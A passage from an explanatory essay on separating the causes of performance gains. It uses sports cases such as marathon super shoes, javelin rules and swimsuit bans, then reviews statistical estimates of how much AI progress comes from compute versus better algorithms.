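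That behaviour may have been a response to the ball, as in the invented league. Batters who saw fly balls carry farther in 2016 and 2017 had a reason to change their swings. The analyst Rob Arthur dates the change in hitting to 2017 rather than 2018, which would put it in the middle of the first surge. Suppose that half of the 40 per cent attributed to launch conditions in 2019 came from batters adapting to livelier balls. Changes in the ball would then have caused 80 per cent of the increase, directly or indirectly, though the committee's split would still correctly describe how the balls left the bat and how far they flew. Tracking data cannot show why a batter changed his swing, because the swing looks the same whether he was adapting to the ball or following a coach's instructions.

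The physicist Roger Blandford, another member of the first committee, told Stanford Report that researchers should change the baseball in some serious way and see what happens to its flight. A laboratory could do that in a few weeks. Finding out how batters respond would take much longer, because they would need time with the new ball to change how they hit.

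## Dated changes, reversals and repeated athletes

Baseball's tracking data separate the batter's contribution from the ball's, but most sports record only results. To divide an improvement among its causes, analysts of those sports have to compare yearly changes in performance with yearly changes in the suspected causes. Regression is the usual tool, but it works badly when all the causes changed together.

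### Why smooth trends cannot be told apart

Suppose that each year marathon times fall by 6 seconds, a measure of shoe quality rises by one point, and runners' carbohydrate intake rises by 2 grams an hour. The shoes could explain the whole improvement if they save 6 seconds per point, and so could the carbohydrate if it saves 3 seconds per extra gram an hour. Both could also contribute, for example at 4 seconds per point and 1 second per extra gram an hour. All three explanations fit every year's results exactly, and another forty years of the same trends would not show which is correct.

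Real trends are less regular, and a regression relies on the irregularities. If it includes both shoe use and calendar year, it effectively removes the straight-line trend from shoe use and from performance, then compares what is left. The shoes get credit only if runners beat their trend in the years when shoe use was above its own. The trend that the two have in common doesn't affect the estimate at all. The cost appears in the standard error:

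standard error of a factor's coefficient = s / √(S × (1 − r²))

Here s is the typical size of the unexplained variation, S is the sum of the factor's squared deviations from its average, and r is its correlation with the other factor. If r is 0.99, the standard error is seven times as large as it would be for two uncorrelated factors. Calendar year is often the second factor, because it stands in for everything that improved steadily. Studies of AI have this difficulty in separating the effect of training compute from that of time.

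Carbon-plated racing shoes, known as super shoes, are a good example. *Influence of advanced shoe technology on the top 100 annual performances* (Rodrigo-Carranza, González-Mohíno and colleagues, 2021) used photographs to identify the shoes men wore in the 100 fastest marathon performances of each year.

| Year | Performances in super shoes | Improvement in the average time on the year before |
|---|---|---|
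| 2015 | 0 | 0 s |
| 2016 | 4 | 3 s |
| 2017 | 21 | 13 s |
| 2018 | 59 | 43 s |
| 2019 | 72 | 35 s |

They report a correlation of 0.96 between shoe use and improvement. The same group cited that figure as evidence for the shoes' effect in a letter, *Comment on “A Pragmatic Approach to Resolving Technological Unfairness”* (2021). But the correlation is calculated from only five data points, and calendar year has a correlation of 0.90 with improvement. A linear trend over time accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in shoe use. In a regression on both shoe use and year, the standard error for shoe use would therefore be almost four times as large as if the two were uncorrelated, and there would be only two more observations than coefficients.

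The first row is also doubtful. The researchers had no data for 2014, so the zero for 2015 is a placeholder. *Effect of Advanced Shoe Technology on the Evolution of Road Race Times* (Bermon, Garrandes and colleagues, 2021) gives an average for 2014, taken from a list that counts each runner only once a year. That average implies that the top 100 men slowed by 23 seconds in 2015. If that figure replaces the zero, the correlation is 0.91 for shoe use and 0.94 for the calendar year.

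Another problem is that the table compares the number of wearers with the *change* in times. If each pair of shoes saves a fixed number of seconds, the improvement should depend on how many runners switched to them that year. The number of wearers rose by 38 in 2018 and by only 13 in 2019, yet times improved by 43 and 35 seconds. Taken literally, the reported relationship implies that runners would keep improving by more than half a minute a year as long as 72 of them wore the shoes.

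The shoes may still have caused most of the improvement, but a correlation between two rising series is weak evidence of that. Better evidence comes from cases where a cause changed abruptly, later disappeared, or reached some athletes before others.

### Dated changes on a background trend

In 1986 athletics officials moved the centre of mass of the men's javelin, which shortened throws. Every thrower had to change on the same date, and a gradual improvement in training or nutrition could not have caused the drop. Officials made the same change to the women's javelin in 1999.

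Foster (2012), in *Modelling the effect of technology on elite sport*, searched for such breaks in 38 running, field, swimming and speed-skating events. He averaged the 25 best performances of each year, so that one exceptional athlete would not dominate, and left out the years before 1948 because of the disruption of the world wars. He then converted the averages to Haake's performance improvement index, with 1948 as 100. Haake, James and Foster (2014), in *An improvement index to quantify the evolution of performance in field events*, applied the method to 13 field events up to 2012. Their equation is

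index = 100 × (L − exp(−a₁ × a₂^d) + c₁ + c₂ + … + Olympic cycle)

The date d is in centuries since 1800. The first two terms are the background trend, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off towards a limit of 100 × L. Each c stands for a dated change. For a new rule, the term is a step, zero before the date and constant afterwards. For equipment that athletes adopted gradually, the term rises in a straight line between two dates and then stays level. The Olympic cycle is a small four-year wave.

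The fitted step for the men's javelin in 1986 is −10.5 points, with an error of 1.4. The average results typically differ from the fitted curve by about 1 point, so the step is easy to see. The women's step, 13 years later, is −9.0 points. The same change had a similar effect at two different dates, so a coincidence with some other event is unlikely.

Foster's largest estimate for technology is in speed skating, where it averages 30.0 index points over ten events. He attributes an average of 18 points to clap skates, whose hinged blade stays on the ice longer as the skater pushes off, and models them as a gradual change from 1996 to 2002. He attributes the rest to better artificial ice and tight suits. The index for races appears to follow the square of the speed, and it had roughly doubled in skating since 1948, so 30 points correspond to about 8 per cent more speed.

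In running, the average effect of technology is −1.1 points, all of it from the switch to automatic timing in the mid-1970s. Timekeepers with stopwatches react late to the gun, so electronic timing made recorded times longer even though runners were no slower. Foster found this effect in five sprint events and entered zero for the other six. In the men's 100 m, the effect was −3.8 points, or 0.20 seconds.

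The background trend accounts for most of the improvement. *An improvement index to quantify the evolution of performance in running* (Haake, Foster and James, 2014) attributes 16.2 to 46.7 points to it, compared with 3.6 to 9.3 points for the arrival of African runners in the longer races. Foster concludes that technology has played a major but not dominant part in sport.

### Problems with the terms and the background

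Haake and colleagues use a lenient method for choosing terms. They start with the background curve and repeatedly add the dated change that most increases the adjusted R-squared, which includes a small penalty for each extra term, until no addition increases it. In an ordinary linear regression, a new term raises adjusted R-squared whenever its estimate is larger than its standard error, which happens about a third of the time for a term with no real effect. In the men's pole vault, the term for the introduction of random drug testing in 1989 stayed in the model although it raised adjusted R-squared by less than 0.0001. Its estimated size was 1.1 points, with an error of 1.6.

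A term also identifies its cause only by its date. The running model includes a step of 0.6 points in the men's 100 m for a "Usain Bolt effect" in 2008. The drop in 1989 coincided with the end of the Cold War, which brought down the state sports systems of eastern Europe. If performances levelled off sooner than the assumed curve allows, the regression would add downward steps to correct the curve. The pattern across events gives some independent support to the drug-testing interpretation. The average drop was 7.0 points in throwing and 1.6 in jumping, and 6.6 for women and 2.8 for men, which makes sense if steroids had done most for strength and for women.

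Foster noticed that one term can interfere with another, and the background curves for women's speed skating show how serious this can be. In the 1,500 m, the curve comes within 0.1 per cent of its limit by 2000, in the middle of the period when skaters adopted clap skates. The model therefore attributes almost all of the later improvement to the skates, and credits them with 30.1 points. The women's 500 m curve doesn't get that close to its limit until 2015, and the estimate for the skates is 15.6 points. (Foster gives 18.7 elsewhere in the thesis, apparently from another version of the model.) All the men's curves keep rising until at least 2034, and the estimates for men are between 9.9 and 19.6 points. Foster suggests that something in female anatomy makes clap skates more useful to women. Another possibility is that the women's background curves flattened too early.

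The estimates also change between publications. Foster's thesis attributes −2.3 points to automatic timing in the men's 400 m, whereas the table in the field-events article gives −0.5. The estimate for pole technology is 11.1 points in the thesis and 7.9 in the article. The article's data extend only two years further, so the differences probably come mostly from the choice of terms and the shape of the background.

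Haake and colleagues attribute the background to population growth, coaching, nutrition and sports science, but they measured none of these. The background is a smooth residual, so it includes the effect of any equipment that improved gradually and has no term of its own in the model. The finding that technology wasn't dominant therefore applies only to technologies that produced a visible break.

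Their accounting also makes the residual too small. In the men's pole vault, the background curve adds 33.5 points by 2012, and composite poles add another 7.9 on top of it. The published "residual global effect" of 20.5 points is the 33.5 minus the poles' 7.9 and the sizes of all the other terms. Subtracting the drops attributed to drug testing is reasonable, because the background presumably included the earlier gains from drugs. But the poles' contribution should not be subtracted, because the background never included it.

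### Swimsuits that came and went

A cause that disappears is easier to separate from a steady trend than one that arrives and stays. *High-Speed Swimsuits and Their Historical Development in Competitive Swimming* (Trinidad Morales, Tamayo Fajardo and González-García, 2019) reviews the best-known case. Full-body suits were already legal at the 2000 Olympics. In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, which had polyurethane panels, and in 2009 other companies sold suits made entirely of polyurethane. Swimmers set 43 world records at that year's world championships in Rome. From 1 January 2010 the sport's governing body limited men to knee-length trunks and women to knee-length suits.

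Laboratory tests did not settle how much the suits helped. Speedo claimed that its suit of 2000 reduced drag by 7.5 per cent, but one test found a reduction of 2 per cent that could have been due to chance. Tests of later suits also disagreed. Race results offer another way to estimate the effect, because performances should have improved when the suits arrived and declined when they went.

*Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* (Anameriç, Cengizel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average times of Olympic finalists. The times below are in seconds.

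| Freestyle event | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 50 m | 22.19 | 22.11 | 21.57 | 21.68 | 21.67 |
| Men's 100 m | 48.95 | 48.80 | 47.77 | 47.87 | 47.96 |
| Men's 400 m | 226.21 | 225.92 | 223.72 | 225.53 | 224.24 |
| Women's 100 m | 54.76 | 54.58 | 53.80 | 53.50 | 53.05 |

Between 1996 and 2004, the men's 100 m finalists improved by about 0.26 seconds from one Games to the next. In 2008, with the new suits, they improved by 1.03 seconds, 0.77 more than the trend. If the suits caused all of that extra gain, the finalists of 2012 should have been about half a second slower after the ban, losing 0.77 seconds but gaining 0.26 from the trend. They were only 0.10 seconds slower. Adding the 0.26 seconds expected from the trend gives an estimated suit effect of 0.36 seconds, less than half the estimate from the suits' arrival.

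The other 0.4 seconds came from something that arrived around 2008 and remained in 2012. Anameriç and colleagues mention new starting blocks, better water flow in competition pools and more sophisticated race analysis, none of which the governing body banned with the suits. A researcher whose data ended in 2008 would have attributed all of this gain to the polyurethane suits. Swimmers may also have learned something from wearing the suits that they retained after the ban, in which case part of the persistent gain is an indirect effect of the suits.

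As with the marathon shoes, interaction can also make the loss on removal differ from the gain at introduction, in this case interaction with better starts or stronger swimmers. Olympic results cannot separate this interaction from the effect of the new starting blocks, and the samples are small. With eight finalists, the difference between two Games has a standard error of nearly 0.2 seconds in the men's 100 m. The men's 400 m finalists lost 1.8 of the 2.2 seconds they had gained, but the women's 100 m finalists got faster despite the ban.

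The best comparison would be between 2009, when the suits were most effective, and 2010, when they were gone and little else had changed. The Olympic series includes neither year. Trinidad Morales and colleagues cite a study of results up to 2010, which found that all the men's records from Rome and 14 of the 17 women's records still stood. This is consistent with a substantial loss of speed once the suits were gone, though records depend on the best swims and are weak evidence about the average.

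### The same runners with and without super shoes

Nobody has banned super shoes as a whole, but runners adopted them at different times. Some runners were faster than others to begin with, so comparing wearers with everyone else does not isolate the effect of the shoes. In the data of Rodrigo-Carranza and colleagues, performances in super shoes were 74 seconds (0.98 per cent) faster on average. Among the 40 men who appeared in the lists both with and without the shoes, the difference was 52 seconds (0.68 per cent). Comparing runners with themselves removes the effect of talent and of anything else about a runner that stays the same.

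Bermon and colleagues also found eight men and six women, among the top 20 of each year from 2016 to 2019, who had marathon times in both kinds of shoe. The men were 102 seconds (1.4 per cent) faster in super shoes, and the women were 181 seconds (2.1 per cent) faster. In the half-marathon, seven men improved by 8 seconds, which could easily be chance.

These estimates imply very different shares of the trend. The average of the 100 fastest men's performances improved by 94 seconds from 2015 to 2019, and by then runners wore super shoes in 84 per cent of the performances with identifiable footwear. If the shoes save 52 seconds, they account for 0.84 × 52 = 44 seconds, or 47 per cent of the improvement. If they save 102 seconds, as Bermon and colleagues estimate, they account for 91 per cent. Both calculations ignore that runners who gain most from the shoes are more likely to make the list,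 which changes its composition.

The share also depends on the starting year. In Bermon and colleagues' lists, the top 100 men improved by 95 seconds between 2016 and 2019 but by only 51 seconds between 2012 and 2019, because 2012 was unusually fast. They consider doping and cool weather as explanations for the fast times in 2012 but don't settle on either.

Most of the repeated athletes must have raced in ordinary shoes first, since hardly anyone wore the new ones before 2017. The later race may also have benefited from better training, more carbohydrate or a faster group of pacemakers, and comparing each runner with himself attributes those gains to the shoes. Runners whose sponsorship contracts kept them in ordinary shoes for longer could serve as a control group, because their improvement over the same years would show how much of the gain came without super shoes. Neither study makes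 this comparison for its repeated athletes. Selection is also a problem, because the studies would not count a runner who did badly in super shoes and fell off the list.

Both teams looked for other explanations. Rodrigo-Carranza and colleagues found no change in the runners' ages or birthplaces or in how hilly the courses were. The 2019 races were slightly warmer and windier than the 2015 races, which if anything would have slowed the runners. Bermon and colleagues found that runners from outside East Africa improved as much as East Africans, so the growing number of East African runners cannot explain the trend. Blood-doping cases were no more frequent in 2017–2019 than before, although these include only the runners who were caught. Neither team had data on training or on what the runners ate and drank.

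These gaps matter more over longer periods. *The impact of advanced footwear technology on running performance and pacing* compares the top ten finishers in five major marathons in 2013–2015 and 2022–2025. Men were 1.7 per cent faster in the later period and women about 4 per cent. The study counts the whole later period as the super-shoe era, without identifying individual runners' shoes. Its model has a term for each athlete, but few careers at this level last from one period to the other, so the result mainly compares different people in different years. The 1.7 per cent therefore includes the effects of everything that changed over the decade. The study reports that it could not control for pacemakers and that the later fields may have been stronger. It also did not control for carbohydrate intake, training methods or doping.

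If the shoes still saved men 0.68 per cent in 2022–2025, they would account for two-fifths of the men's improvement. But manufacturers have kept improving them, so an estimate based on the first models may be too low.

In an experiment, researchers decide who wears which shoes, so shoe use is no longer tied to the date, but the results can still be unclear. *Advanced footwear technology in well-trained athletes* reports an outdoor trial in which 36 athletes each ran once in each of three super shoes and an ordinary racing shoe. The trial found no average difference in running economy, although earlier laboratory work had suggested savings of around 4 per cent. Individual results ranged from 12 per cent worse to 14 per cent better. Whatever shoes they wore, the athletes used less oxygen in the second run than in the first, and less again in the third. Randomising the order of the shoes stopped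 this drift from systematically favouring one model, but with only one run per shoe, the drift still added a lot of noise. The researchers recommend at least two runs in each shoe, with the second set in reverse order.

### Careers that overlap

Comparing athletes with themselves can also link periods that no single athlete spans. If one runner competed in the 1980s and 1990s and another in the 1990s and 2000s, the second can be compared with the first in the decade they shared. The statisticians Berry, Reese and Larkey built a model on such chains in *Bridging Different Eras in Sports* (1999), which covers ice hockey, golf and baseball. In simplified form,

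performance = athlete's ability + effect of age + effect of the season

Berry, Reese and Larkey's model implies that conditions became easier if most golfers who play in two successive seasons score better in the second, after adjustment for age. If the returning players score the same but the average improves, it implies that the newcomers are better than the players they replaced. The model also allows the distribution of talent to differ from decade to decade.

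Allowing for age is difficult because race times may not be enough to determine its effect. Suppose that runners keep the same marathon time throughout their careers, but that each year's 30-year-olds are 5 seconds faster than those of the year before. Age could have no effect and each new generation could be more talented, or every generation could be equally talented, with ageing slowing runners by 5 seconds a year and improvements in shoes and food speeding them up by the same amount. Both explanations predict the same time for every runner in every race.

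Sociologists and demographers call this the age–period–cohort problem. A simple version of the model is

performance = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Age is always the year minus the birth year. An analyst can therefore add any number to a and c and subtract it from p without changing any prediction. This is perfect collinearity, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. The data do determine a + p, which is how fast an athlete changes during a career, and p + c, which is how fast athletes of a given age change from year to year. In the example, these sums are 0 and 5 seconds of improvement.

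To separate the trends, the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that runners neither improve nor decline with age between 27 and 30. Small errors in this assumption accumulate. If ageing actually slows those runners by 2 seconds a year, the model will underestimate the yearly improvement in conditions by 2 seconds, or a minute over 30 years, and attribute the difference to better generations. Retirement makes this error more likely because athletes who decline quickly drop out, which makes ageing look milder than it is.

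The problem affects only the straight-line parts of the three trends. Overlapping careers can still show that ageing speeds up after 35. They can also show that runners of all ages suddenly improved in the same season, since neither age nor birth year would produce a jump on one date.

The model also assumes that a season's conditions help everyone equally, but super shoes may not have. Between 2015 and 2019, the fastest tenth of the performances studied by Rodrigo-Carranza and colleagues improved by 1.74 per cent and the slowest tenth by 1.27 per cent. If the shoes do more for faster runners, no single season effect is right for all runners. Even a correct season effect would combine everything that changed for runners that year, including shoes, drinks and pacing, without showing how much each contributed.

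## Statistical decompositions of AI progress

Statistical studies of past AI models usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the simplest version of the calculation. If an index of capability would rise in proportion to training compute when methods stay the same, then

capability = A × training compute

and A, the quality of the algorithms, is capability divided by compute. If capability rises 50-fold while compute rises tenfold, algorithms have improved fivefold.

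Unlike growth accountants, who use income shares as weights, AI researchers have to estimate the effect of compute from the same models whose progress they want to explain. If they underestimate that effect, they overestimate algorithmic progress.

### Efficiency that grows with the calendar

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance is loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of a text better. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and data sets grow, and let efficiency improve with the date:

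L = E + (A / N^α) × exp(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × exp(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D the amount of training data and Y the year. E is the loss that no model could avoid, which the preferred version sets to zero. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by exp(a/α) and the data by exp(b/β). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of a/α + b/β per year.

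Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolate that better algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a log scale, physical compute accounts for 58 per cent of that growth and algorithms for 42 per cent.

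The 22,000-fold figure is very uncertain. Over nine years, the ends of the confidence interval give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold, which would make the algorithms' share 27 or 55 per cent. The study's data also contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Such an example would require somebody to have trained a model with 2014 methods on an enormous amount of compute, which is unlikely.

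Ho and colleagues (2024) also estimated that the transformer was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2 (with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of the algorithmic gains on a log scale. They add that this could be too low if the transformer also made it possible to use much larger amounts of compute productively. That joint effect would be counted in the regression as a gain from compute.

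### Shares that depend on the pair of models

Both this study and an earlier one on image recognition use the Shapley rule to divide the improvement from one particular model to another among its causes. The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), covers 124 models that classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data. Each curve rises with the logarithm of its input and with the year.

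| Earlier model | Later model | Larger scale (compute or model size, and data) | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Images* | | | |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 29% | 71% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 56% | 44% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 75% | 25% |
| *Language* | | | |
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

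For image models, algorithms' share of the improvement ranges from 24.9 to 70.6 per cent, depending on which two models are compared. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises the result as about 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data. This is close to the split for AlexNet and ViT-H/14, but far from the split for many other pairs.

The range is little evidence of whether researchers innovated faster in some years than in others, because the model assumes that they improved algorithms at a constant rate. By its estimates, a year of algorithmic progress improves performance as much as multiplying compute by roughly 2.7. If the amount of data stays the same, the model therefore attributes more than half of the progress to algorithms when compute grows more slowly than that, and less than half when it grows faster. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their data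 are too poor to show whether the pace of innovation changed.

The choice of scale matters little here. No algorithm share changed by more than 1.5 points when Erdil and Besiroglu measured performance in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a score p) instead of percentage points. Accuracy rose by at most 28 percentage points between any two of the models, too little for the two scales to diverge much.

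For language, the shares attributed to algorithms in the table are lower than the 42 per cent attributed to them in the growth of effective compute. The 42 per cent comes from long-run trends on a log scale. The Shapley figures divide the fall in predicted perplexity, a measure derived from loss, and compare prominent models from years when developers were increasing scale very quickly. Neither method can separate better algorithms from better data, because a cleaner text collection and a more efficient way of learning from it both reduce the amount of data a model needs.

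### Compute across all models and at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a later and larger data set of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, after a correction for lucky guesses. They estimated

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

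The period effect measures progress that all developers share. There are three periods, each nine months to a year long. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is the advantage that a company's models have over those of small developers with the same compute. It includes good data sets and "teacher" models that help train smaller ones. The remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing an effect by 0.789 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The effect of the last period, compared with the first, is 0.692, so shared progress had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. By the same conversion, DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Microsoft's about 60 times as efficiently. Among models by the same developer, after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile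 used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

The estimate of shared progress depends heavily on which models are in the regression. The last column of the table shows the published coefficients after conversion.

| Models included | Number | Effect of tenfold compute | Effect of last period | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
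| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The period effects in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the last row, the period effect is only slightly larger than for all models, but the estimated effect of compute is much smaller, which raises the estimate of shared progress from 7.5-fold to 51-fold. Many of the largest models are proprietary, and their compute figures are outsiders' guesses. Errors in those guesses would tend to lower the estimated effect of compute and so overstate the speed of shared progress. In the full sample, the middle period's effect is already 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared progress after the middle of 2024.

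Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all models, but 77 per cent of the best model's performance in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. These figures are consistent because the first is a share of the differences between models, while the other two are shares of a single model's performance.

The 32 per cent is a Shapley share of R-squared, so it describes differences in score among the 809 models. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and the data set usually assigns them the base model's compute, so compute cannot explain why two such versions score differently. The figure could be the same even if the best models improved through compute alone.

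The 77 and 88 per cent are shares of a single model's score. Calculating them requires a starting level of compute, because a log scale cannot include zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if that level is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, presumably the compute of the smallest models in the data. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would instead give 62 and 84 per cent.

Compute accounts for about 115 per cent of the improvement in the best model's score between the first and last periods, a share that neither figure above measures. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 per cent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3. The model-specific remainder contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models,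 than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. Together, the factors other than compute account for −15 per cent of the improvement.

The large contribution of compute comes from a 5,000-fold increase, from about 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. There is reason to doubt that compute at the frontier grew this much. The two models came out less than two years apart, and at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for leading models, compute would have risen less than 25-fold. Part of the gap arises because Llama 2 70B was not the world's best model in the first period, as OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

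The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the remainder would rise by the same amount, assuming the coefficients stayed the same. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's estimates, the best model in the last period was DeepSeek V3, compute grew about 80-fold, and its contribution was 1.5. This is still the largest contribution, but its share is unclear because the total rise is 1.8 when calculated from the scores, 1.2 when the published components are added up, and 2.5 in the table.

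The analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, because the data do not include the compute they use while answering. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, although compute remains the main driver. The data end in March 2025, so the 88 per cent figure is weak evidence about the period since, in which reasoning models have led.

### When better laboratories choose their own compute

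Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticises the assumption in the 2024 equation that everyone has equally good algorithms in any given year. Some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and a laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its algorithms work in small experiments. Scale may therefore be correlated with the unmeasured quality of algorithms. If so, the regression would attribute some of the effect of one to the other.

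Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and by 5 points a year through better methods, and compute grows tenfold every two years. The score then rises by 10 points a year, half of it from compute. A year of better methods raises the score as much as using 3.2 times the compute.

Now suppose that laboratories with ten times the compute of their rivals also have methods worth 2 extra points. Their models score 12 points higher than their rivals' in the same year, and the regression attributes all 12 to compute. It therefore attributes 6 of the 10 points gained each year to compute and only 4 to methods. It estimates that a year of better methods is worth a 2.2-fold increase in compute, which is too low. If the laboratories with better methods instead use less compute, a tenfold increase in compute appears to add only 8 points. The regression then attributes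 6 points a year to methods, and the estimate is 5.6-fold, which is too high.

Whitfill proves this result for the amount of training data and measures its size in a simulation using the data-set sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When the true rate of progress is 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality lowers the estimate to 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 93 per cent. He warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

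He also thinks that the sign of the correlation is hard to know. Companies with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, in which case the usual estimates are too low. But a company with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with less data, and has little reason to pay for more. The estimates are then too high.

Whitfill's one piece of evidence suggests that the estimates of the rate of progress are too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 regression puts it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is b divided by β, so using the experimental value with the same b would make the rate about one-ninth as large. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass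 argument, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. One of that study's authors, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The developer effects used by Mertens and colleagues partly deal with this problem. They remove any advantage of a major developer that stays constant over the period, but not one that grows. If a company improves its methods and increases its compute together, the regression still attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

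A third approach is to estimate the effect of compute only from models that share the same methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, the method behind Epoch AI's index. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of models that differ in size but have the same training recipe. With k known, b is the part of each model's capability that compute does not explain.

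Only three model families had enough data, each with four models and all made by Meta. The average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimates for the three families are 5, 4 and 20, and their confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues (2025) are suspicious of the 20-fold figure, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no good reason to exclude it.

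The same study implies a much larger share for algorithms than the comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 does. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods at fixed compute could account for about 0.3 of that, or 54 per cent. Because k is uncertain, their contribution could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or roughly 18 to 91 per cent. These data include reasoning models, so part of the disagreement may come from real differences between the periods and models studied.

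### Catching up and moving the frontier

Published rates of progress also differ because some measure catch-up progress and others measure progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Progress at the frontier is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that nobody has reached.

Catch-up progress is easier to observe. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through their compute figures. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an early example by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

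The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy in image recognition halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 0.7 months for 88 per cent. Early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach the higher level, so nearly all the progress there is attributed to algorithms. Single models can also distort the estimated trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that repeating this gain every month would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold.

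| What the rate measures | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Methods of the most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Most efficient methods at each date | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Catching up to a fixed capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The first two rows convert the 8.4-month halving time and the 7.5-fold gain into yearly rates. The next two rows come from Ho and colleagues (2025). Tracking the models with the best algorithms gives a faster rate than tracking the most capable models, which may owe their capability to size rather than better algorithms.

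The last row is an estimate by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Epoch AI lists his median across capability levels, which is 16-fold. A weighted average of the same levels gives about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Catch-up can be faster because followers can train their models to imitate the leader's, as DistilBERT imitated BERT. The leader can't save compute this way because it has no better model to imitate. A 60-fold fall in the compute needed to match last year's best model therefore doesn't mean that effective compute at the frontier grew 60-fold.

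The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows the same contrast within one data set. Among major developers, the compute of the smallest model scoring at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this fall, but at the frontier both were small compared with the growth in compute. Including small developers makes the fall almost 8,000-fold, so its size depends heavily on a few unusual models.

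The error bars in Epoch AI's review of such estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The interval for the 2024 study, which the review recalculated with newer data, is 1.5- to 64-fold, much wider than the original. The reviewer's best guess for all training, including the later stages that most studies leave out, is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

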